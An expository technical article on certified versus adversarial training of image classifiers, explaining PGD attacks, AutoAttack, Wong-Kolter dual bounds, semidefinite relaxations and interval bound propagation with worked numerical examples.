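# Certified training with dual bounds and adversarial training: how network depth changes the accuracy gap

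## Worst-case loss, estimated from below and from above

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Usually it is a photograph with changes too small for a person to notice. Researchers have two main ways of training neural networks to resist such changes. Adversarial training runs an attack during training and fits the network to the altered inputs it finds. Certified training computes a provable upper bound on the loss any attack could cause, and adjusts the network to lower that bound. Adversarially trained networks are usually more accurate, but certifiably trained ones come with proofs that hold against every attack of a stated size. The size of this accuracy gap, and how it changes with network depth, depends on how each method estimates the worst-case loss.

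### The min-max objective

A classifier $f_\theta$ takes an input $x$, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a score, called a logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the largest logit. Ordinary training adjusts the weights $\theta$ by gradient descent to lower a loss $L(f_\theta(x), y)$, which is large when the logit of the correct class $y$ is low relative to the others.

Robustness needs one more ingredient, a limit on how far the input may move. This is the perturbation radius ε, measured in a stated norm. Most of the work on certified training uses the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel. With ε = 8/255, every pixel may move by up to 8 steps on the usual 0–255 brightness scale, all of them at once, so the allowed inputs fill a box around $x$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote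 the training goal as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the worst-case loss, the highest loss that any allowed change $\delta$ can cause. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to make this loss small on average over the data.

The inner maximum is the hard part. Most of these networks use ReLU units, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero, and the loss as a function of the pixels then has many separate peaks. Finding the highest peak exactly is NP-hard. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, give a sense of the cost: Reluplex, an early exact solver, can take several hours on one example for a network with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 neurons. Training would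 have to solve such a problem for every image on every pass through the data. Practical methods therefore replace the worst-case loss with something cheaper, which lies on one side of it or the other:

$$L(f_\theta(x_{\text{adv}}),\,y) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y) \;\le\; \overline{L}(x,y)$$

The left-hand side is the loss at one concrete input $x_{\text{adv}}$ that an attack has found. It cannot exceed the maximum, because it is one of the values over which the maximum is taken. The right-hand side is a dual bound, which provably cannot fall below the maximum. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) describes adversarial training as minimising the left-hand side and the original form of certified training as minimising the right-hand side.

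### From below: attacks and adversarial training

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Despite its name it climbs the loss, and it changes the pixels while leaving the weights alone:

1. Start from a random point in the box around $x$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel.
3. Move each pixel by a fixed step α in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Pull any pixel that has left the box back to its edge. This is the projection.
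5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of steps.

Each PGD step computes $x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^t),y))\big)$, where Π is the projection. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale. Adversarial training runs this attack on each training image, then takes an ordinary gradient step on the weights using the attacked image in place of the clean one. Danskin's theorem justifies this method by showing that, under smoothness conditions, the gradient at the exact inner maximum is a descent direction for the outer problem. ReLU networks violate those conditions and PGD finds the maximum only approximately, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in training.

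Mądry and colleagues tested the lower estimate by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points for each of several images. For each image, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but allowed that isolated points with higher loss might exist. The estimate still depends on how many steps PGD takes. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, 50.0% under seven PGD steps and 45.8% under twenty.

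PGD can also fail badly. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace many failures to the fixed step size and the usual cross-entropy loss. If a network is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero and the attack has no direction to follow, even though an adversarial example may be nearby. They propose AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adapt the step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. FAB searches for the smallest change that flips the label, and Square Attack is a random search that needs no gradients. An input counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds on it.

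Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. It gave a lower accuracy than reported for all but one, and the drop was more than ten percentage points for 13. One CIFAR-10 model still classified 79.67% of images correctly under the adaptive PGD attack on cross-entropy, but only 40.22% under the full ensemble. A CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group dropped only from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, so the conjecture about PGD was roughly right for networks trained that way.

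AutoAttack remains the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for robustness, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses a reduced version that omits one attack and runs 40 steps instead of 100, and reports that the resulting accuracies are about 0.5% above the RobustBench figures. That difference is small, but it matters when comparing two networks whose accuracies are only about a point apart.

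### From above: weak duality

Upper bounds come from a different idea, which a toy problem can show. Suppose the task is to maximize $3a + 2b$ subject to $a + b \le 4$ and $a \le 2$, with neither number negative. Any pair that meets the constraints gives a lower bound on the maximum. For example, $a = b = 1$ shows that the maximum is at least 5. Combining the constraints gives an upper bound. Three times the first constraint is $3a + 3b \le 12$, so $3a + 2b$ cannot exceed 12. Twice the first plus once the second gives $3a + 2b \le 10$, which is the exact maximum because $a = b = 2$ reaches it. The multipliers (3 and 0, or 2 and 1) are the variables of the dual problem, and multipliers that satisfy its constraints are called dual feasible. Weak duality is the fact that any dual feasible multipliers give a valid upper bound.

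*A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth et al., 2018) applies this to neural networks, where the constraints are the equations that relate each layer's values to those of the layer before. The method drops these equations and, for each one, adds to the objective a multiplier times the amount by which the values violate it. Values from an actual pass through the network violate none of the equations, so they remain candidates with the same objective value as before. The maximum over the larger set of candidates therefore cannot be lower than the true maximum, whatever the multipliers. A user can stop improving the multipliers at any time and still have a valid bound.

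Boyd and Vandenberghe point out in *Convex Optimization* that weak duality also holds for nonconvex problems, which is why dual bounds work for networks. Without convexity, however, the bound from the best multipliers is not guaranteed to equal the true maximum.

In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2018) certify predictions by computing a lower bound on the margin, which is the correct class's logit minus another class's. If the bound over the whole box is positive for every other class, no allowed change to the input can alter the prediction. Their training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, obtained by putting the same margin bounds into the loss function.

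A failed certificate is much less informative than a successful one. The margin bound may fall below zero because an adversarial example exists, or because the bound is loose and the true margin is positive everywhere. Dvijotham and colleagues call such a method sound but incomplete, meaning that everything it proves is true but it can fail to prove some true claims. Wong and Kolter's results on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, show how many images this can leave undecided. At ε = 0.1 (with pixel values from 0 to 1), PGD produced errors on 4.11% of test images for their certifiably trained network and the certificate failed on 5.82%, which leaves 1.71% with neither an attack nor a proof. On an ordinarily trained network, PGD succeeded on 81.68% of images and the certificate failed on all of them, leaving 18.32% undecided.

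Complete verifiers can settle undecided cases by splitting the problem into smaller pieces and bounding each one, though in the worst case the computation grows exponentially with network size. Because researchers run these verifiers after training, certified training no longer always minimises a sound bound. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) explain in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that many recent methods minimise a blend of the attack loss and an upper bound. This blend may fall below the worst-case loss, so any guarantee has to come from the verifier. "Certified training" here covers these methods because their objective still includes an upper bound.

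### Two meanings of "primal"

The word "primal" has two uses in this literature, one associated with lower bounds on the worst-case loss and the other with upper bounds. Adversarial training is primal because it evaluates the loss at concrete inputs, which are feasible points of the original maximisation. Wong and Kolter instead replace the exact set of values a network can produce with a larger set that is easier to optimise over (a relaxation). This gives a linear program, which is the "primal" whose dual they use. The linear program's solution may consist of unit values that no real input produces, so it is generally not an attack.

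Salman and colleagues sort verification methods into those that take the primal view of a relaxation and those that take the dual view, and prove that under mild conditions the two have the same optimum. For the margin $m$ against one rival class, the order is:

$$\text{any feasible dual value} \;\le\; \text{best dual value} = \text{relaxed primal optimum} \;\le\; \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} m(x+\delta) \;\le\; m(x_{\text{adv}})$$

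These inequalities are the reverse of those for the loss because a small margin means a large loss. Every term to the left of the true minimum, including the relaxed primal, can support a certificate. Adversarial training uses only the last term. Below, "primal training" means training on the loss at concrete inputs, specifically adversarial training unless otherwise noted.

### Accuracy measures and gaps

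Losses drive the training, but published comparisons mostly use accuracies, and there are three of them.

- Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the network classifies correctly.
- Attack accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a named attack. A stronger attack can only lower it, so it is an upper limit on true robust accuracy.
- Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves correct classification throughout the allowed region. A better verifier can only raise it, so it is a lower limit on true robust accuracy.

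Note that the direction flips here too: an attack gives a lower estimate of the loss and an upper estimate of the accuracy.

The clean gap is the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy minus that of the certifiably trained network. The robust gap is the same difference in attack accuracy, with the same attack used on both networks. Certificate slack is a single network's attack accuracy minus its certified accuracy. This slack can be small. Croce and Hein found 93.96% attack accuracy and 93.32% certified accuracy for a certifiably trained MNIST network, a slack of 0.64 points.

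Suppose now that a reader takes the headline figure for each method, which is attack accuracy for the adversarially trained network (A) and certified accuracy for the certifiably trained one (C), and subtracts. The result mixes two differences:

$$\text{attack}_A - \text{certified}_C \;=\; \underbrace{(\text{attack}_A - \text{attack}_C)}_{\text{robust gap}} \;+\; \underbrace{(\text{attack}_C - \text{certified}_C)}_{\text{certificate slack of } C}$$

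The following numbers are invented to illustrate this.

| Measure (invented figures) | Network A, adversarially trained | Network C, certifiably trained | A minus C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 84% | 60% | 24 points (clean gap) |
| Attack accuracy | 52% | 42% | 10 points (robust gap) |
| Certified accuracy | 3% | 36% | −33 points |
| Certificate slack | 49 points | 6 points | |

Subtracting the headline figures gives 52 − 36 = 16 points, of which 10 are robust gap and 6 are slack. If a better verifier proved another 3% of the inputs safe for network C, the difference would shrink to 13 points with no change to either network. The 16-point figure is a poor estimate of A's true advantage, but it is a valid upper bound on it, because A's true robust accuracy is at most 52% and C's is at least 36%.

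De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, avoid the mixture by running AutoAttack on both kinds of network, which gives the clean and robust gaps directly. Even then, each gap is specific to the two networks compared. Certified training methods have settings that trade clean accuracy against certified accuracy, and Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, show that reporting one setting per method can mislead. Their systematic search often found settings that beat the published ones on both measures. If a gap appears to change with depth, part of the change may therefore come from settings that suited one depth better than another.

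### What "deeper" can mean

Depth is the number of successive weight layers, and width is the number of units or channels in each layer. An experimenter can add depth in at least three ways, each of which also changes something else.

The simplest way to make a network deeper is to stack more layers of the same width. In a fully connected network with $n$ units per layer, each extra hidden layer adds about $n^2$ weights and $n$ ReLU units, so any effect could come from the added depth or from the larger size.

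Holding the parameter count fixed removes the second explanation but makes the layers narrower, which might itself reduce accuracy. Doubling the number of hidden layers, for example, means dividing the width by about √2, from 1,000 units to roughly 707.

The third way is to add layers inside residual blocks, where a shortcut adds the block's input directly to its output. Very deep networks usually have these shortcuts because they make training easier. The shortcuts also let signals bypass the added layers, so a result for a 20-layer network with shortcuts may not hold for a 20-layer network without them.

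These distinctions limit what existing results can show. Mądry and colleagues found that larger networks withstand attacks better, but this is a finding about width, because they enlarged their MNIST network by doubling the filters and the fully connected units, and their CIFAR-10 network by making its layers ten times wider. De Bartolomeis and colleagues used a plain convolutional network on MNIST, a residual network on CIFAR-10 and a wide residual network on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Their gaps differ across the three, but the data, the radius and the architecture all change together, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the number of layers.

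## How a dual bound is derived and trained on

Certified training needs good multipliers for every training image and every rival class, and needs new ones after each weight update. Weak duality does not provide a way to find them, and solving an optimisation problem each time would be far too slow. Wong and Kolter showed that a single backward pass through the network, much like the one that computes a gradient, gives multipliers good enough to train on.

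### Relaxing the network to a linear program

Write the network as alternating linear layers and ReLUs, with $z_1$ as the input:

$$\hat z_{i+1} = W_i z_i + b_i, \qquad z_i = \max(\hat z_i, 0)$$

The hat marks a unit's value before the ReLU, and the last of these vectors, $\hat z_k$, holds the logits.

The inputs in the box of radius ε around an image produce a set of possible logits, which Wong and Kolter call the adversarial polytope. The smallest margin over this set determines whether the image is robust. This minimum is hard to find because the set is generally not convex, so they enclose the set in a larger convex one.

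All of the enlargement happens at the ReLUs. Suppose a unit's pre-ReLU value $\hat z$ lies between known bounds ℓ and $u$. If both bounds are positive, the unit simply passes its value on. If both are negative, it outputs zero. Either way the unit is linear over the whole box and needs no relaxation. An unstable neuron, with ℓ < 0 < $u$, has a bend in its graph. The triangle relaxation allows any pair $(\hat z, z)$ that satisfies

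$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge \hat z, \qquad z \le \frac{u(\hat z - \ell)}{u-\ell}$$

The first two inequalities follow the ReLU's graph. The third sets an upper bound, the straight line joining the graph's endpoints at $(\ell, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. Together they describe a triangle, the smallest convex set containing the graph. The upper bound is furthest from the graph at $\hat z = 0$, where the ReLU outputs 0 but the triangle allows values up to $-u\ell/(u-\ell)$. For $\ell = -2$ and $u = 2$, this maximum is 1.

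With the triangles in place, every constraint is linear. The smallest relaxed margin is the solution of a linear program:

$$\min\; c^\top \hat z_k \quad \text{subject to the linear layers, the input box and the triangles}$$

Here $c$ has a 1 for the correct class, a −1 for the rival and zeros elsewhere. A standard solver could find this minimum, but the program has a variable for every unit in the network, and each image needs one program per rival class.

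### The dual as a backward pass

Taking the dual means giving each constraint a multiplier. Let ν be the multipliers on the linear-layer equations. For an unstable unit, let λ be the multiplier on the ceiling, μ the one on $z \ge 0$ and τ the one on $z \ge \hat z$. Multipliers are dual feasible if λ, μ and τ are nonnegative and the coefficients of every free variable cancel. For an unstable unit in layer $i$, with the ceiling written as $(u-\ell)z - u\hat z \le -u\ell$, this gives two equations:

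$$(u-\ell)\lambda - \mu - \tau = \hat\nu, \qquad \nu = u\lambda - \tau, \qquad \text{where } \hat\nu_i = W_i^\top \nu_{i+1}$$

Away from the triangle's corners, a solution cannot lie on the ceiling and on one of the lower edges at once. A multiplier is zero at the optimum unless its constraint holds with equality, so λ absorbs the positive part of $\hat\nu$, and μ and τ share the negative part. Substituting this into the second equation gives a rule that runs from the output back to the input, starting from $\nu_k = -c$:

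$$\nu = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{unit always off}\\ \hat\nu & \text{unit always on}\\ \dfrac{u\,[\hat\nu]_+}{u-\ell} \;-\; \alpha\,[\hat\nu]_- & \text{unit unstable}\end{cases}$$

Here $[\cdot]_+$ and $[\cdot]_-$ are the sizes of the positive and negative parts, and α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the negative part assigned to τ.

Wong and Kolter call this the dual network, and it is almost identical to backpropagation. Both pass a signal back through the transposed weight matrices, set it to zero at units that are off and leave it unchanged at units that are on. They differ at unstable units, where the dual network scales the signal by a factor between 0 and 1. Because the pass starts from −$c$, a positive $\hat\nu$ means that raising the unit lowers the margin. An attacker would therefore raise units with positive $\hat\nu$, where the ceiling matters, and lower units with negative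 $\hat\nu$, where the lower edges matter. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) still eliminates the network's values from the Lagrangian in this way to derive a backward rule for the ReLU multipliers.

The value of the dual at these multipliers is

$$J = -\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\nu_{i+1}^\top b_i \;-\; x^\top\hat\nu_1 \;-\; \varepsilon\|\hat\nu_1\|_1 \;+\; \sum_{i=2}^{k-1}\;\sum_{j\ \text{unstable}}\ell_{i,j}[\nu_{i,j}]_+$$

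- The first term collects the contributions of the biases.
- The second is the contribution of the unmodified input.
- The third is the most an attacker can gain directly from the pixels. The vector $\hat\nu_1$ holds the sensitivity to each pixel, and the worst change moves every pixel by ε in its own harmful direction, so the absolute values add up.
- The last term is the charge for the ceilings. Since ℓ is negative, every unstable unit with a positive ν lowers the bound, by the ceiling's height at $\hat z = 0$ times $\hat\nu$.

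If the box contains no unstable units, the last term vanishes and $J$ is the exact minimum margin.

Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, and the best choice recovers the optimum of the linear program. Wong and Kolter skip this search and fix α at $u/(u-\ell)$, the same slope as on the positive side. Each unstable unit then multiplies its signal by a constant, which makes the whole backward pass linear but the relaxation somewhat larger. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) shows that fixing the slope this way is equivalent to replacing the triangle with the region between two parallel lines.

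Fixing the slope can loosen the bound. For example, if the margin is ReLU($x$), with $x$ between −1 and 1, the true minimum is 0, and α = 0 finds it. The fixed slope of ½ lets the relaxed unit fall to −½, so $J$ = −0.5. The gap seems to be small on networks trained with the bound. Wong and Kolter solved the linear program exactly for their MNIST classifier and found that $J$ was extremely close to the exact optimum after certified training, but much further from it on random or ordinarily trained networks.

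### A robust input that goes uncertified

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to work through by hand. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ each range over [−1, 1], so the box has centre (0, 0) and radius 1. The hidden units are $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, and the margin is $2.5 - h_1 - h_2$.

The sum $h_1 + h_2$ is convex, so it is largest at a corner of the square. It equals 2 at (1, 1) and (1, −1), and 0 at the other two corners. The true minimum margin is therefore 0.5, and the input is robust. PGD easily finds this value from a start such as (0.3, 0.1), where both units are on and the gradient points along $x_1$. It moves to the right-hand edge, where the margin is 0.5. If PGD starts in the left quarter of the square, where both units are off, the gradient is zero and it stays at a margin of 2.5. This is one reason to use several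 random starts.

The dual bound takes five steps:

1. Both pre-ReLU values range over [−2, 2]. Both units are unstable, with slope 2/(2 + 2) = ½.
2. The pass starts from $\nu_3 = -1$. The output weights are −1 and −1, so $\hat\nu_2 = (1, 1)$.
3. Multiplying by the slope gives $\nu_2 = (½, ½)$.
4. The first layer's transposed weights give $\hat\nu_1 = (½+½,\; ½-½) = (1, 0)$.
5. The bias contributes 2.5, the centre of the box 0, the pixels −1 and the two ceilings −1 each, so $J = 2.5 - 1 - 2 = -0.5$.

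The bound is negative, so it fails to certify a robust input. Better multipliers would not help, because −0.5 is also the optimum of the linear program. The relaxed problem reaches this value at the input (1, 0), for example. Both pre-ReLU values are 1 there, so the true ReLU outputs are also 1, but the triangle relaxation allows each output to be 1.5.

Each hidden unit lies between 0 and 2, so plain interval arithmetic gives a weaker lower bound on the margin, 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5. But $h_1$ reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and $h_2$ only at (1, −1), so no single input produces both of the maxima that interval arithmetic adds. The dual bound avoids part of this error by keeping the link between each unit and the inputs, which intervals discard, so the effects of $x_2$ on the two units cancel in step 4.

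### Computing the bounds on hidden units

The triangles depend on ℓ and $u$, which must be computed for every hidden unit before the backward pass. In the first hidden layer, the exact range is the unit's value at $x$, plus or minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its incoming weights. For later layers, Wong and Kolter reuse the dual by treating each hidden unit as the network's output. They compute $J$ with $c$ = 1 for the lower bound and with $c$ = −1 for the upper bound, reversing the sign of the second result. The ranges in one layer determine its triangles, which are then used to compute the ranges in the next layer, so a loose range in an early layer enlarges the triangles in later ones.

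This step takes the most computation. Linearity lets the algorithm update stored matrices at each layer instead of starting over, but it still has to send one vector through the network for every input pixel and another for every unstable unit. In the worst case, the computation grows with the square of the number of hidden units. Wong and Kolter's MNIST classifier had only two convolutional and two fully connected layers, yet 100 passes through the data took about five hours on one graphics card. They estimated that this was between 100 and 1,000 times as long as ordinary training.

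### From margin bounds to a training loss

A margin bound for each rival class is enough to bound the loss. Let $J(x)$ now be a vector with one entry per class, zero for the correct class and the margin bound for each of the others. Wong and Kolter prove that

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\;\le\;L(-J(x),\,y)$$

The proof uses two properties of the cross-entropy loss. First, adding the same number to every logit leaves the loss unchanged, so one can subtract the correct class's logit from all of them. The correct class then has logit 0, and each rival's logit is minus its margin. Second, the loss rises whenever a rival's logit rises, and no rival's logit can exceed its entry in −$J$. Replacing the logits with −$J$ therefore gives at least the worst-case loss. With more than two classes, this adds further slack because the formula assumes the worst case for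 every rival at once, while the worst input for one rival may not be the worst for another.

In the two-input example, with two classes, the losses are as follows.

| How the margin is obtained | Margin | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified input (0, 0) | 2.5 | 0.08 |
| Worst allowed input | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Dual bound | −0.5 | 0.97 |
| Intervals | −1.5 | 1.70 |

Adversarial training would use a loss of 0.47 for this input if the attack finds the worst-case perturbation. Certified training with the dual bound would use 0.97, so the input would influence the weight updates about as much as one that an attacker could actually get misclassified.

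Everything in $J$, including ℓ and $u$, is differentiable with respect to the weights, so standard gradient methods can minimise the bound. The optimisation is more fragile than usual. Some of Wong and Kolter's MNIST runs at ε = 0.1 got stuck, depending on the random initial weights. These runs all converged when ε started at 0.05 and rose to 0.1 over the first half of training.

### Residual networks and random projections

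The derivation so far assumes that each layer feeds only the next one. Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, remove this restriction with Fenchel conjugates. The conjugate of a function $f$ is

$$f^*(y) = \max_x\; x^\top y - f(x)$$

which is the most by which a linear function with slope $y$ exceeds $f$. Conjugates appear because attaching multipliers to the equations between layers splits the dual into one small problem per layer. Let $f_{ji}$ be the function that takes layer $i$'s output $z_i$ to its contribution to a later layer $j$. The problem for layer $i$ is

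$$\min_{z_i}\;\nu_i^\top z_i - \sum_{j>i}\nu_j^\top f_{ji}(z_i)$$

Its value is minus the conjugate of the function that is zero when all of these equations hold and infinite otherwise. The sum covers every later layer that uses $z_i$, including any that use it through a shortcut. Replacing the conjugate with anything larger keeps the bound valid, so each type of layer needs only a rule for passing ν backward and an amount to subtract from the bound. Wong and colleagues call this pair a dual layer.

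| Layer | Backward rule | Amount subtracted from the bound | Exact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, $Wz+b$ | multiply ν by $W^\top$ | $\nu^\top b$, with ν taken at the layer's output | yes |
| ReLU | multiply each entry of ν by 0 (off), 1 (on) or $u/(u-\ell)$ (unstable) | $-\sum \ell[\nu]_+$ over unstable units, with ν taken after scaling | no |
| Shortcut | add ν from the block's exit to ν at its entrance | nothing | yes |

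For a plain ReLU network, these rules reproduce Wong and Kolter's $J$. In a residual block, the shortcut stays in the dual network and runs in the opposite direction, as it does in backpropagation. The shortcut adds no looseness, since all the looseness comes from the ReLUs. Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using their mean and variance, is also linear once those statistics are fixed. However, it tends to centre pre-ReLU values near zero, where the ReLU relaxation is loosest. Wong and colleagues found that it may help training converge but makes the bound worse.

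The quadratic cost comes from two quantities, $\|\hat\nu_1\|_1$ and the sum over unstable units, which the algorithm needs for every unit whose range it computes. Wong and colleagues estimate both with random numbers from a Cauchy distribution. If the entries of a vector $R$ are independent standard Cauchy variables, then $v^\top R$ is distributed like $\|v\|_1$ times a single Cauchy variable, and the median of its absolute value is exactly $\|v\|_1$. So the median over $r$ random vectors estimates the norm without the algorithm ever forming $v$. The fixed slope is essential here: because the dual network is linear, the random vectors can go through it in place of a separate vector for each pixel. The sum over unstable units reduces to the same problem, because ℓ is negative:

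$$\sum_j \ell_j[\nu_j]_+ = \tfrac12\Big(-\sum_j|\ell_j\nu_j| + \sum_j \ell_j\nu_j\Big)$$

The first sum on the right is another ℓ1 norm, and the second requires one extra vector. For a fixed $r$, the total computation grows linearly with the number of hidden units.

In a benchmark on one convolutional layer, the exact method ran out of memory at roughly 50,000 hidden units, while the projections handled 4.2 million in under a second. Most of the experiments used $r$ = 50, though 10 was enough on MNIST. Wong and colleagues used this method to train a residual network with about 107,000 hidden units on CIFAR-10, and each pass through the data took 28 minutes.

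The median is only an estimate. If it falls below the true norm, the computed $J$ is too high and is not a valid certificate. Such errors are acceptable during training, which needs only a useful gradient. They appear to raise certified error only modestly. On a small MNIST network, it was 4.99% after training on estimates and 4.48% after training on exact bounds. The reported certified error rates use the exact bound, which can be computed at test time because there are no gradients to store.

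When even this takes too much computation, Wong and colleagues offer a certificate that holds with high probability. It uses a different estimator and inflates each estimate enough that all of them are very likely to be upper bounds. On Wong and Kolter's MNIST network, a certificate involves 6,572 estimates. Ensuring that all of them are upper bounds with 99% probability requires ten repetitions of 200 projections each and increasing the largest of the ten results by about 28%.

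### A semidefinite dual for networks with one hidden layer

*Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) starts from a bound on the gradient instead of the triangle bound on each unit. Let $g$ be the rival class's logit minus the correct class's logit, which is the negative of the margin. A change within the box can raise $g$ by at most ε times the largest ℓ1 norm of the gradient of $g$ anywhere in the box.

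For a two-layer network, meaning one hidden layer and an output layer, the gradient is $W^\top \mathrm{diag}(v)\,s$. $W$ holds the first layer's weights, $v$ is the difference between the two classes' output weights, and $s$ lists the slope of each hidden unit, which for a ReLU is 0 or 1. Working out which combinations of slopes can occur is hard, so they allow every value between 0 and 1:

$$g(x+\delta)\;\le\; g(x) + \varepsilon\max_{s\in[0,1]^m,\;t\in[-1,1]^d} t^\top W^\top \mathrm{diag}(v)\,s$$

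The vector $t$ is there to write the ℓ1 norm as a maximum. The problem is still hard, and closely resembles MAXCUT, the NP-hard task of splitting a graph into two parts with as many edges as possible between them. MAXCUT has a well-known semidefinite relaxation, which replaces the products of pairs of variables with the entries of a matrix that may have no negative eigenvalues. Applying it here gives a convex problem with the dual

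$$\min_{q}\; D\,\lambda^+_{\max}\big(M-\mathrm{diag}(q)\big) + \sum_i\max(q_i,0)$$

where $M$ is a $D \times D$ matrix built from the weights, and $\lambda^+_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue, or zero if all of them are negative. Any vector $q$ gives a valid bound, so Raghunathan and colleagues adjust $q$ by gradient descent together with the weights, and each bound requires one leading eigenvalue. The result does not depend on the image, so one computation per pair of classes serves the whole dataset.

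In the two-input example, the semidefinite relaxation allows the margin to drop by at most $1+\sqrt2 \approx 2.41$ from its value of 2.5 at the centre. The margin is therefore at least 0.09, which is enough to certify the input, while the triangle relaxation could not certify it. For a box of radius 0.2 around (−0.5, 0), the linear program gives the tighter bound. Both units are off throughout that box, so the linear program gives the exact margin of 2.5. The semidefinite bound is only 2.02 because it still allows the units' slopes to reach 1.

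Trained networks show the same complementarity much more strongly. Raghunathan and colleagues compared two MNIST networks with 500 hidden units at ε = 0.1, one trained on each bound. The semidefinite bound certified that no attack could cause more than 35% error on the network trained on it, but gave 93% for the network trained on the linear-programming bound. The linear-programming bound gave 26% for its own network and 99% for the other. PGD caused only 15% and 22% error on the semidefinite and linear-programming networks respectively, so the 93% and 99% figures reflect failures of the certificates, and training had fitted each network to one particular bound. The comparison covers only two-layer networks because the derivation applies only to them.

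### Lagrangian multipliers and interval bound propagation

Dvijotham and colleagues, whose *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* relaxes the equations between layers, arrive at a dual with no constraints on its multipliers. They attach multipliers to the ReLU equations as well as the linear ones. A shorter version, which keeps each ReLU exact, brings out the connection with the backward pass:

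$$m(x+\delta)\;\ge\;\min\;\Big[c^\top\hat z_k + \sum_{i=2}^{k}\nu_i^\top\big(\hat z_i - W_{i-1}z_{i-1}-b_{i-1}\big)\Big], \qquad z_i=\max(\hat z_i,0)\ \text{ for } 1<i<k$$

In the minimum, each $\hat z_i$ ranges freely over the box between $\ell_i$ and $u_i$, and $z_1$ ranges over the input box. Only the multipliers link one layer to the next, so the problem splits into a separate one for each unit. For a ReLU, it is enough to compare the values at $\ell$, 0 and $u$. Dvijotham and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks the best multipliers in their dual give the same bound as the triangle linear program. The dual also applies to other activation functions, such as the sigmoid.

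Cheaper methods correspond to particular choices of multipliers. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) points out that methods which propagate linear bounds through a network evaluate the Lagrangian at one suboptimal point, found in a single backward pass. The two-input example makes this concrete. Writing $a_1$ and $a_2$ for the pre-ReLU values, both in [−2, 2], the bound is the minimum of

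$$2.5-\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(a_2)+\nu_1(a_1-x_1-x_2)+\nu_2(a_2-x_1+x_2)$$

With $\nu_1 = \nu_2 = ½$, the values from the backward pass, each unit contributes $a/2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(a) = -|a|/2$, which is at least −1, and the inputs contribute $-x_1$, also at least −1. The lower bound is therefore 2.5 − 2 − 1 = −0.5, which equals $J$. With both multipliers set to zero, the inputs drop out and each unit contributes at least −2, so the lower bound is 2.5 − 4 = −1.5, the same as the interval bound.

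The same thing happens in a network of any depth. Set $\nu_k = -c$, so that the terms in $\hat z_k$ cancel, and set the multipliers of all earlier layers to zero. What remains is

$$m(x+\delta)\;\ge\;\min_{\ell_{k-1}\le\hat z_{k-1}\le u_{k-1}} c^\top\big(W_{k-1}\max(\hat z_{k-1},0)+b_{k-1}\big)$$

This is the margin bound from interval bound propagation (IBP) if $\ell$ and $u$ come from interval arithmetic. IBP is therefore also a dual bound, with multipliers that drop every connection between hidden layers.

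Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, compute the intervals from a centre $p$ and a radius $r$ for each unit. A linear layer turns these into

$$p' = Wp+b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU acts on the two endpoints $p'-r'$ and $p'+r'$ separately. The whole calculation costs about as much as two ordinary forward passes, with no backward pass to find multipliers and no separate pass for each unstable unit.

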